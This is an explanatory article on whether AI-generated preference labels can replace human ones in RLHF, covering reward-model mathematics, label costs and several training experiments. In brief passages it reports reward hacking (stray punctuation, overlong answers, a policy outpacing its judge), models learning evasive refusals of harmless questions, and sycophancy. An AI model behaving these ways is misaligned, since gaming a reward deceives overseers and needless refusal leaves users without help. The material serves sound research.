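# Can AI feedback fully replace human preference data?

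## What preference data does and what replacing it would mean

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word over a very large body of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that a model with only this training tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text held, including harmful ones. Developers therefore train it further to shape how it answers people. Much of this further training uses preference data, which records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge found better. Each judgement is called a label. In early systems people supplied the labels, and the method was named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now also use other language models to supply labels or scores, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

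An AI label costs a small fraction of what a human label costs, which raises the question of whether developers still need people to compare answers. The answer depends on what full replacement would cover, because labelling is only one of several points where people take part in the process.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Before using preference data, developers usually train the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, explain that developers go further because good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone, safety or creativity rarely have one correct form that a model could copy. Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing a good one, which Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*,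 a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, counts among the core intuitions for why the data works so well.

The developer samples two answers to a prompt from the model and asks someone to pick the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The label records only that the first answer was preferred to the second, not that it is good. A label can still be useful when both answers are wrong.

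Next the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Usually this is a pretrained language model whose final layer the developer has swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two answers, then

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

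where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Say answer 1 has a reward of 2 and answer 2 a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a labeller picks answer 1. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73. Only differences matter, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself.

Training adjusts the reward model until this formula makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked answer 1 and 1.31 if the labeller picked answer 2, so labels that contradict the current scores change the model most. If 100 people compared this one pair and 73 of them picked answer 1, the best-fitting gap in reward would be $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. A reward gap is therefore the log-odds of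 the labellers' choices. The reward model learns about quality only from these choices, so it matters a great deal who the labellers are. The formula also assumes that all labellers share one underlying scale of preference, which Liu and colleagues identify as unrealistic for real groups of annotators.

The last step trains the language model itself, called the policy, to produce answers that score well. The developer maximises

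$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if the starting model splits its probability equally between two answers whose rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time with $\tau = 1$, 88% with $\tau = 0.5$, and almost always with $\tau = 0.1$.

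The penalty is there because the reward model is an estimate, fitted to a limited sample of answers. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike any in that sample, and training steers it toward the ones the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated answers among its usual forms. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study that trained models with AI feedback and with human feedback, reports that the policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking. The researchers removed these before anyone rated the summaries. When behaviour gradually moves away from what people want while the measured reward stays high, this is usually called drift.

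Preference labels are most useful when they compare answers from the current model or a close relative of it, so developers who want the best results collect new comparisons as the model improves. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, according to Lambert. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, still need these comparisons but use them to update the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

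### What changes when a model supplies the label

In the basic form of AI feedback, only the labelling step changes. An AI judge, meaning a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers, replaces the human labeller. In one version, Lee and colleagues gave the judge a short instruction on what makes a good answer, sometimes a worked example or two, then the text with both candidate answers, and finally an unfinished line such as "Preferred Summary=". They took the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one, which produces a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. The order of the answers can sway a judge, so they ran every pair again in reverse order and averaged the two results. In some runs they also had the judge write out its reasoning first.

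Liu and colleagues describe the replacement statistically as substituting an AI stand-in for the human probability of preferring one answer. Suppose, as before, that 73% of people would pick answer 1, but the judge puts the figure at 90%. The fitted reward gap is then $\ln 9$, about 2.2, where human labels would have given 1.0, and with $\tau = 1$ the trained policy produces answer 1 nine times in ten. Nothing later in the process corrects this error. Random errors from pair to pair (noise) would average out over many labels, but errors that lean the same way each time (bias) would go straight into the policy. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias and AI data is the reverse.

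The judge's instructions may be a single sentence, a constitution (a written set of principles, an approach Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI), or a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted, for one prompt or one kind of prompt). A more radical variant, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, uses no preference data. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This removes the reward model, which can become outdated, but makes every reward depend on the judge's rating at that moment.

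Some tasks need neither human nor AI labels, because a program can run the code or check the sum and return a reward of one or zero. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to preference data, since they work only where a machine can verify the answer, and even there they capture only a narrow part of what people want. The dispute over AI feedback is mostly about what these checks can't measure.

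### Where people enter, and three versions of the claim

People touch this process at five points, and an AI judge removes only one of them directly.

- They write the principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used about ten, which they chose "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way for research purposes". Models can now draft rubrics too, though a person still writes the instructions for drafting them.
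- They choose the prompts, and with them the range of situations the model learns to handle. Bai and colleagues took theirs from crowdworkers whose job was to bait the model into harmful replies. Developers often have a model multiply a stock of seed prompts, and the seeds are often human work.
- They label the pairs. In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, AI labels replaced human ones for harmlessness only. The labels for helpfulness still came from people.
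- They have trained the judge. The model that criticised and rewrote harmful answers for Bai and colleagues had itself been through RLHF on human helpfulness labels. The judge in the experiments of Lee and colleagues had not been through reinforcement learning, but it had learned to follow instructions from example answers, and these carry human judgement as well wherever people wrote or selected them.
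- They check the result. Lee and colleagues had three people rate the answers to each of roughly 2,000 test inputs, about 18,000 ratings in all, and Bai and colleagues relied on crowdworkers to compare finished models.

The claim that AI feedback can replace human preference data comes in three versions, depending on how much human input it removes. The first version says that a developer can complete a given project without any new human labels. People still check the outcome, and the judge may have been trained on any number of human labels in the past. The second version adds that the judge must not have learned from human labels either. This is a much larger step than it looks, because a developer who buys no human labels still relies on them if the judge was tuned on someone else's human preference data. The third version removes human judgement even from checking, so that models label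 the pairs and the same or other models decide whether training worked. In all three versions, people still write the principles, choose the prompts and decide what the model is for.

Stronger versions of the claim need stronger evidence. Researchers usually train one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then ask people which model's responses they prefer. A tie supports the first version. It can also support the second if no human labels went into developing the AI judge. It can hardly support the third, because people did the checking, and the result shows at most that the AI-trained model passed that one check.

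In that last step, people compare the result against the ground truth, the standard that labels are meant to capture. For a sum, this is the correct answer. For most of what a chat model does, it is the considered judgement of the people the model is meant to serve, which is harder to determine than it sounds.

### What a label costs

Most of the pressure to replace human labels comes from their price. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data in 2026 costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. Lambert's *Lecture 7* also marks these figures as estimates. Bai and colleagues describe tens of thousands of labels as typical for RLHF and trained some of their own preference models on several hundred thousand, so 100,000 comparisons is a realistic quantity.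 At Lambert's prices, that many would cost between $100,000 and $1 million or more from people and under $1,000 from an AI judge, a difference of at least a hundredfold.

An older calculation by Lee and colleagues gives a smaller gap. At GPT-4's list price at the time, they put the cost of an AI label at $0.06, based on two passes of about 830 prompt tokens and 61 reasoning tokens each. A human label cost $0.67 at Google Cloud's annotation rates, about eleven times as much. They warn that this comparison leaves out the training of annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller. By either calculation the AI label is far cheaper, though a judge that reasons at length before each verdict would cost more than Lambert's figure suggests.

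Collecting human preference data also takes time. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, a smaller one costs around $500,000, and buyers should expect to throw away a good part of the early batches.

These costs strongly support the first version of the claim and give very little support to the other two. Suppose a developer has a judge label all 100,000 pairs and pays people to label 2,000 of them to measure or correct the judge. At $1 per human label, the total is under $3,000, compared with $100,000 for full human labelling. At $10, it is under $21,000, compared with $1 million. The developer saves roughly 97% while keeping the human check, and dropping the check would save only another 2% or so. The human labels used to train an existing judge add no cost for a developer who uses it.

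### The two positions

Those who favour replacement argue that AI judges are cheaper, faster and more consistent than human labellers. A developer who wants to change what the model aims for can rewrite a principle and relabel everything, whereas human labelling would require new instructions and a new contract. Bai and colleagues give this as one of their motives. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) blames them for biases such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pieces of text and failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the experimenter secretly swapped their choice. If people agree with each other only some of the time, a judge that agrees with them about as often is arguably as good as can be expected. Zheng and colleagues found this level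 of agreement for GPT-4, as *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) recounts. On this view, human labels are themselves a proxy, so developers should prefer a cheaper proxy of the same quality.

Those who doubt replacement point out that an AI judge can agree with people on average and still disagree with them in particular cases, and reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward exactly those cases. Without fresh human labels as ground truth, a policy can drift unnoticed while its reward keeps rising. The method also assumes that the judge already has good values. Bai and colleagues say that scaling up supervision this way works only if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with the model's and the supervisor stays aligned with the intended goals. An AI judge has little to go on in matters of taste, specialist work and tasks too new to appear in its training.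 *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* cites work in which judges of harmfulness performed close to chance on the unusual material that deliberate attacks on a model produce. A judge can also be consistently wrong, and Wu found that AI judges, too, often missed swapped choices once their earlier reasoning was out of view. Lambert holds that AI feedback "will never fully replace human data", yet he advises newcomers to start with it and expects only larger operations to add people later. His "never" is a judgement from experience in the field, and he says that no study has yet mapped the right balance between the two across domains.

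## Training experiments that swap human labels for AI labels

The most direct way to test whether AI labels can replace human labels is to train the same model twice and change only the labels. Both runs start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and use the same prompts, pairs of answers and training method. Published experiments follow this design to varying degrees. In several, something else changed along with the labels, or an AI model graded the outcome instead of people, which affects the strength of the evidence.

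### Replacing the harmlessness labels

Bai and colleagues replaced human labels with AI labels only for harmlessness. Their preference data contained 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the labels. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts behind the AI comparisons, and a model generated the other 140,335 from examples.

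Training had two stages. In the first, a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful answered each provocative prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge chose the less harmful one according to a principle picked at random from a set of 16. The researchers fitted a single reward model to these labels and the human helpfulness labels, then trained the policy against it.

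Crowdworkers then chatted with two models at a time and chose the reply they preferred at each turn. This gave 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 saved versions of the models. The models trained with AI labels for harmlessness were significantly more harmless than those trained with human labels for both goals, and they were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness.

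This result doesn't settle whether the AI judge was the better labeller, because the runs differed in more than their labels. The AI-label runs started from the model tuned on rewritten answers, while the human-label runs started from a plain pretrained model. The standard for a good answer also changed between the labelling and the test. When Bai and colleagues collected their human harmlessness labels for an earlier project, they asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which probably favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human-label model had therefore learned a habit that the test penalised, which Bai and colleagues suspect lowered its score. Fresh human labels collected under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap.

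When trained for too long, the AI-label models also became harsh toward users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. By trial, Bai and colleagues found a few remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and they used all 16 principles because relying on a single one had given less robust results. When the judge reasoned before answering, it put nearly all the probability on one answer every time, so they forced its probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. In the formula that links labels to rewards, a 99% verdict implies a reward gap of 4.6 and a 60% verdict a gap of only 0.4, so the cap sharply limits the influence of any one label. The researchers noticed these problems, and judged the remedies, partly by reading the model's answers.

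### Replacing all the labels

Lee and colleagues pointed out that this earlier work had not compared human and AI feedback directly, so they compared the two on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task they took a public set of human comparisons, about 92,000 for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on the same pairs relabelled by an AI judge. The judge was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, and the policies and reward models were all PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller one.

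Human raters ranked the answers for the first two tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they preferred the first model named to the second. The baseline is the model before any reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels over baseline | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
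| Human labels over baseline | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| AI labels over human labels | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

Adjusting for length matters because raters tend to like longer answers, and both trained models wrote longer summaries (164 and 161 characters on average) than the baseline did (132). Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. The adjustment removes more than half of the apparent gain over the baseline on summaries but barely changes the comparison between the two label sources.

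A tie in this experiment means that the raters' preference did not differ significantly from an even split, which does not show that the models are equally good. If a comparison rested on 500 independent judgements, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, so a true preference of 53 to 47 for human labels could easily pass as a tie. The study rules out a large advantage for human labels on these tasks, but not a small one.

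AI labels produced better results than human labels on harmless dialogue. Raters judged 88% of the AI-label model's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the baseline, so switching from human to AI labels halved the share of harmful answers. However, this measure doesn't penalize useless answers. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless. The human labels for this task may also have been unusually noisy. The reward model trained on them matched held-out human labels 72.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% for helpfulness and 79.3% for summaries.

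The reward models trained on AI labels matched those held-out human labels even less often, at 69.7%, 67.8% and 74.2% respectively, yet they produced policies that people liked as much or more. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy imperfectly predicts the quality of the policy it will produce, and that the only way to know how good the policy is is to train it and ask people to rate it.

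The quality of the judge's labels still mattered. In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers that differed only in the judge's prompt. The first prompt gave labels that agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and the second 78.0%. Raters preferred the second summariser 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. The researchers stress that they compared only one pair of models, but the result suggests that a two-point difference in agreement can have a visible effect.

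Lee and colleagues chose the judge's prompt by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, so the AI-label run still used human labels to tune the judge. A developer with no human labels for a new task would have to guess at the prompt and could get worse results than Lee and colleagues report.

### Judges no stronger than the policy

In the main experiment, the judge was far larger than the model being trained. Lee and colleagues also tried a judge of the same size, PaLM 2 XS, for summarisation. It was worse than the large judge, agreeing with human labels only 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of cases it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the order of the summaries. Raters still preferred the resulting summariser to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the large judge. After the length adjustment, both figures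 were 59%.

One plausible explanation is that averaging over both orders cancels much of the judge's position bias, leaving a weak but useful signal that becomes clearer over tens of thousands of pairs. If so, the result depends on the researchers having known about the judge's main fault and being able to cancel it.

Direct scoring, without a reward model, did better still. With the small judge, raters preferred the directly scored summariser to the baseline 74% of the time (65% adjusted for length), and to the summariser trained through a reward model 60% of the time (56% adjusted). For helpful dialogue, the same checkpoint served as judge and starting policy, and the trained model beat it in 66% of comparisons. This suggests the model could recognise better answers than the ones it usually wrote. It is also evidence that useful feedback need not come from a stronger model, at least for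 a limited improvement that people then confirm.

### Weak demonstrations and strong judges

A gain over the baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued that many reported gains from AI feedback came from a poor starting point, which they traced to the example answers (demonstrations) used for supervised fine-tuning.

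In a common recipe at the time, a developer fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, trained it further on pairs of answers labelled by the stronger GPT-4, and then used GPT-4 to grade the result. The model improved after the second step, but that step was also its first exposure to GPT-4's standards. The improvement might therefore come from learning through preferences or simply from learning from a stronger model, and the recipe gives no way to tell which.

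To separate the effect of GPT-4's preference labels from the effect of imitating GPT-4's answers, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models, from families including Llama and Mistral, in three ways. They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The first version imitated GPT-3.5's answers. The second did so on 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's labels on the other 90%. The third imitated GPT-4's answers on all the prompts and used no preference data. GPT-4 then judged each model's answers to 805 test instructions against those of an older OpenAI model.

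AI feedback often raised the win rate over the first version by more than ten percentage points, though the smallest Llama model gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But for every base model, the models that simply imitated GPT-4 did as well as or better than those trained with its labels. When the researchers had GPT-4 both write the demonstrations and label the pairs, feedback added little or nothing to imitation alone. They found the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

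The test favoured policies trained on AI feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied their training labels and graded the results. Policies trained by imitation still performed as well.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation using a toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by a known true reward. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers, while another learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, labelled using the true reward. The second policy improves on the student but still does worse than the first.

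Preference training only reweights the answers a model already gives, so it can do little with those the model almost never gives. If the student writes an answer once in 1,000 attempts, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative, the optimal policy with $\tau = 1$ writes it about once in 370 attempts. A lower $\tau$ makes the answer more frequent, but it also pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors, and the reward model was trained on few excellent answers. In the language-model runs, the researchers reduced this problem by including one of the teacher's answers in every pair. They also say that feedback could overtake imitation if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher.

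This study shows that beating a supervised baseline is weak evidence for AI feedback, particularly when the baseline learned from a weaker model. It also suggests that if a strong model can write the demonstrations, a developer may get most of the benefit without any preference data. For a model, unlike a person, comparing two answers can take more work than writing one, because the judge has to read both. The study had no run with human labels, so it can't show that human labels are better than AI labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People may write mediocre demonstrations and still recognise a good answer, which could explain why RLHF improves on supervised fine-tuning so reliably.

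The same objection applies to the gains over the baseline in the Google experiments. The baseline summariser had learned from summaries by Reddit users. These demonstrations were fairly weak, since raters preferred both trained models' summaries to them in about 80% of cases. Lee and colleagues did not test a model that imitated PaLM 2 L's summaries, and such a model might have done just as well. The objection does not affect the tie between human and AI labels, because both runs started from the same baseline. It is harder to reconcile with the experiment in which one checkpoint served as both judge and starting policy, because the judge had no advantage over the policy. The two studies also differ in method, as Lee and colleagues rewarded newly generated answers during training and had people rate the outcome, while Sharma and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs and had a model grade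 the outcome.

### Experiments with newer judges

AI judges have improved greatly since PaLM 2 and GPT-4, but much of the later work compares AI labels with other AI labels. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), for example, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs labelled by their own judging system, and separately trained the same model on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset labelled by GPT-4. The system's labels gave consistently better results on a range of tests, even when it ran on small open models that cost much less than GPT-4. This is good evidence that AI labels are getting better and cheaper, but it doesn't show how they compare with human labels. An April 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues still cites the Google study for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback in summarisation and dialogue.

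*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI labels with human labels. It used the same two sources of human preference data as Lee and colleagues, Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o supplied the AI labels. The researchers trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by direct preference optimisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each version's answers with those of the supervised baseline on about 4,000 test inputs. The table gives each version's win rate.

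| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Human labels after correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |

The first two rows repeat the Google result with a newer judge. With 4,000 test inputs, the margin of error on each figure is about 1.5 points, so the results from GPT-4o's labels and the original human labels are hard to tell apart. On dialogue, though, neither set of labels produced a model clearly better than the baseline, so the tie there is poor evidence that AI labels can replace human ones.

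The third row shows a different result. Xu and colleagues suspected that many of the human labels were mistakes, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The corrected labels raised the dialogue win rate by almost five points. The corrections required no new human judgements, because the reward model relied on patterns common to about 161,000 existing human comparisons.

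A similar clean-up did little for the AI labels. Xu and colleagues ran their correction procedure on labels from GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the judge, without adding any human labels. After five rounds, agreement with the corrected human labels on dialogue had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%. This is roughly what one would expect if the human errors were mostly noise and the AI errors mostly bias. The evidence is limited because the corrected labels came partly from a reward model, which may have made them easier for other reward models to learn, and because Claude graded the outcome. At most, it suggests that human labels contained information about dialogue that GPT-4o's labels lacked, even though an individual human label was no better.

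Whether human or AI labels produce the better model can also depend on the training method. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the labels came from a probe, a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Researchers compared models trained on the probe's labels with models trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dialogue data, and had people rate a small sample of the answers. The original labels gave better results with direct preference optimisation, but the probe's labels gave better results with a related method called IPO. The researchers attribute this to direct preference optimisation being more sensitive to errors in the labels.

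### Sending the hard comparisons to people

In the last two rows of the table, the judge labels almost all the pairs and people label the rest. How much this helps seems to depend on which pairs people label. Lee and colleagues had tried the simplest way of combining the two sources, training one reward model on the full sets of human and AI labels. The resulting summariser beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. Xu and colleagues found that having people label randomly chosen pairs helped only a little.

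Their alternative is to look for the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The researchers then calculate, for each pair, the reward of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the reward of the answer it rejected. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices. A gap near zero or below means the label fits that pattern poorly, even though the reward model was trained on it. The labels with the most negative gaps are probably mistakes, so the method reverses them automatically. People relabel the pairs with the next lowest gaps.

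The next reward model trains on the AI labels with large gaps and on the human labels, each repeated four times because the AI labels far outnumber them. The method leaves out many of the pairs in between, since their labels are unreliable and there are too many to send to people. The cycle then repeats, and each new reward model yields a different set of doubtful pairs. To save labels, the researchers run these cycles on a quarter of the data and use the final reward model to label the rest.

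Agreement with the corrected human labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the dialogue pairs (about 9,700 of 161,000), and from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labeled 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500 of 93,000). Policies trained on the combined labels had higher win rates than those trained on a full set of corrected human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out ambiguous pairs. With labels from GPT-4o mini, a weaker judge, the win rate on summaries was 56.4%, but adding targeted human labels raised it to 62.4%, level with GPT-4o.

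These figures come with a large caveat, because whenever the method required a human label, the researchers used the corrected label already in the dataset instead of collecting a new one. Measured against those corrected labels, the original annotators were right about 75% of the time on dialogue and 80% on summaries, almost the same as GPT-4o's starting accuracy. A developer who hired ordinary annotators for the doubtful pairs would get noisier labels than the experiment used, and probably noisier than those annotators' average, since these pairs are difficult. More careful annotators might come closer to the reported gains, and a developer could afford them with only a few thousand pairs to label.

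The method also misses mistakes that the judge makes consistently, because it looks for labels that are out of line with the judge's other choices. The reward model learns consistent mistakes as part of the pattern, so the affected pairs get large gaps and look reliable. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing people a sample of the most confident pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or under 161 pairs for dialogue. That is enough to detect a judge that has misunderstood the task, but too few to find a bias confined to one kind of prompt. The check never found a problem in their experiments. Other researchers have developed formulas that use a small human sample to correct biased AI labels more systematically.

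### Limits of the design

All of these experiments used short answers. The reward models of Lee and colleagues read at most 128 tokens of response, roughly 100 words, and Sharma and colleagues cut every prompt and answer to a combined 512 tokens. The results provide little evidence about whether a judge that can compare two-sentence summaries can also compare two long reports, or two attempts at a programming task that takes hours.

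Most of the experiments also ran for a single round, with the pairs and labels fixed before training began, unlike the repeated collection behind models such as Llama 2. Over a longer run, the judge can become outdated if the policy becomes more capable than the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) deliberately created this situation by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics with a smaller, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two were about equally good at the start, but the policy soon became better. Because each problem had a known answer, unlike tasks in chat and summarisation, the researchers could tell when the judge rewarded a wrong one.

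Sharma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used an AI model to grade the outcome. This makes it harder to tell whether AI feedback can replace human feedback, because the grader may share the AI judge's preferences and reward behaviour that people would dislike. To reduce this risk, Xu and colleagues used a grader from a different company than the judge and told it to favour concise answers, since AI judges are known to like long ones. In the study that tested the probe labels, human and AI graders agreed on the direction of all six comparisons checked. The sample was small, though, and graders who agree on which of two models is better overall may still disagree about particular kinds of answers.

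The human labels in these experiments were also of ordinary quality. They came from paid annotators working through large volumes of short comparisons, and the experiment with corrected labels suggests that better ones would have been harder for AI labels to match. Bai and colleagues found that changing the instructions to raters was probably enough to alter the gap between two models. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend that developers treat the judgement of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard, but none of these experiments compared AI labels with labels from such experts.

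## How human labels and AI labels go wrong

A labeller who gives the same verdict on a pair every time produces labels without noise, but can still be wrong every time. This weakens one of the main arguments for AI judges, that they are more consistent than people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that noise is the main problem with human labels and bias the main problem with AI labels, which would make AI labels the greater worry.

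Measurements support about half of this rule. Human labels are noisy, but they are also systematically biased. AI judges have systematic biases too, but these are much smaller in the strongest judges than in older ones, and even strong judges are less consistent than the rule implies.

### How firmly people hold their choices

The simplest sign of noise is that people disagree about the same pair. In Anthropic's dialogue data, which several of the training experiments used, annotators and researchers agreed on about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wu, who cites this figure, recruited 50 crowdworkers to label pairs from the same data, and their labels matched the existing ones only 56.1% of the time.

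Suppose every pair has one better answer and two labellers each find it independently with the same probability. If they agree 63% of the time, each is right about 75% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. Xu and colleagues measured a similar accuracy when they compared the original annotators' labels with their own corrected labels. Wu puts the noise in this dataset at 10% to 15%, well below what this simple model implies.

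In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, each participant compared 20 pairs of answers and explained half of the choices on a separate page, which showed only the answer they had picked. Four times per participant, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Only 11 of the 50 participants ever objected, to 18 of the 200 swaps in total. In 42 cases, participants defended the swapped answer using details that appeared only in that answer. In another 69 cases, their explanation fitted the answer they had really chosen, but they did not object. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either answer.

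This experiment did not corrupt any labels, because each swap came after the participant had chosen. Real annotation tools often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. AI models also sorted the explanations, and counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so. But someone with a firm reason for preferring one answer would probably notice being shown the other, so the result suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly. This is evidence that human labels are noisy, but we can learn little from it about whether they are biased.

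In a separate experiment, Wu measured how much unstable labels would damage a reward model. The experiment flipped labels at random in the existing dataset of about 160,000 training pairs and did not use the participants' choices. The smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out pairs with 10% of labels flipped, and 4.5 points with 30% flipped. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped, and the larger model's gap halved at 33%. A developer who watched only accuracy would see little sign of the problem.

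The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People seem likely to be least stable on close calls, which would make this result worrying, but Wu's evidence that swaps go unnoticed more easily on close calls comes from AI judges.

Noisy labels can also bias the reward model. When 30% of the labels were flipped, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29. As the labels carried less information about quality, the reward model relied more on length. Both of Wu's reward models were small (86 million and 2 billion parameters), and wrong labels affected the larger one less, so the models developers use in practice may be more robust.

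### Human errors that lean one way

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many human labels don't record a preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. They searched two public datasets with 100-point scales for cases where the same person had rated near-identical material more than once. In PRISM people score model answers, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. One person gave the same greeting and reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two wordings of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

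These swings don't simply cancel out across a large panel, because less consistent annotators also tend to rate prompts as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the steadier half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less steady half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A panel that counts everyone equally is therefore more permissive than its steadier members. Developers can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance, since neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted it.

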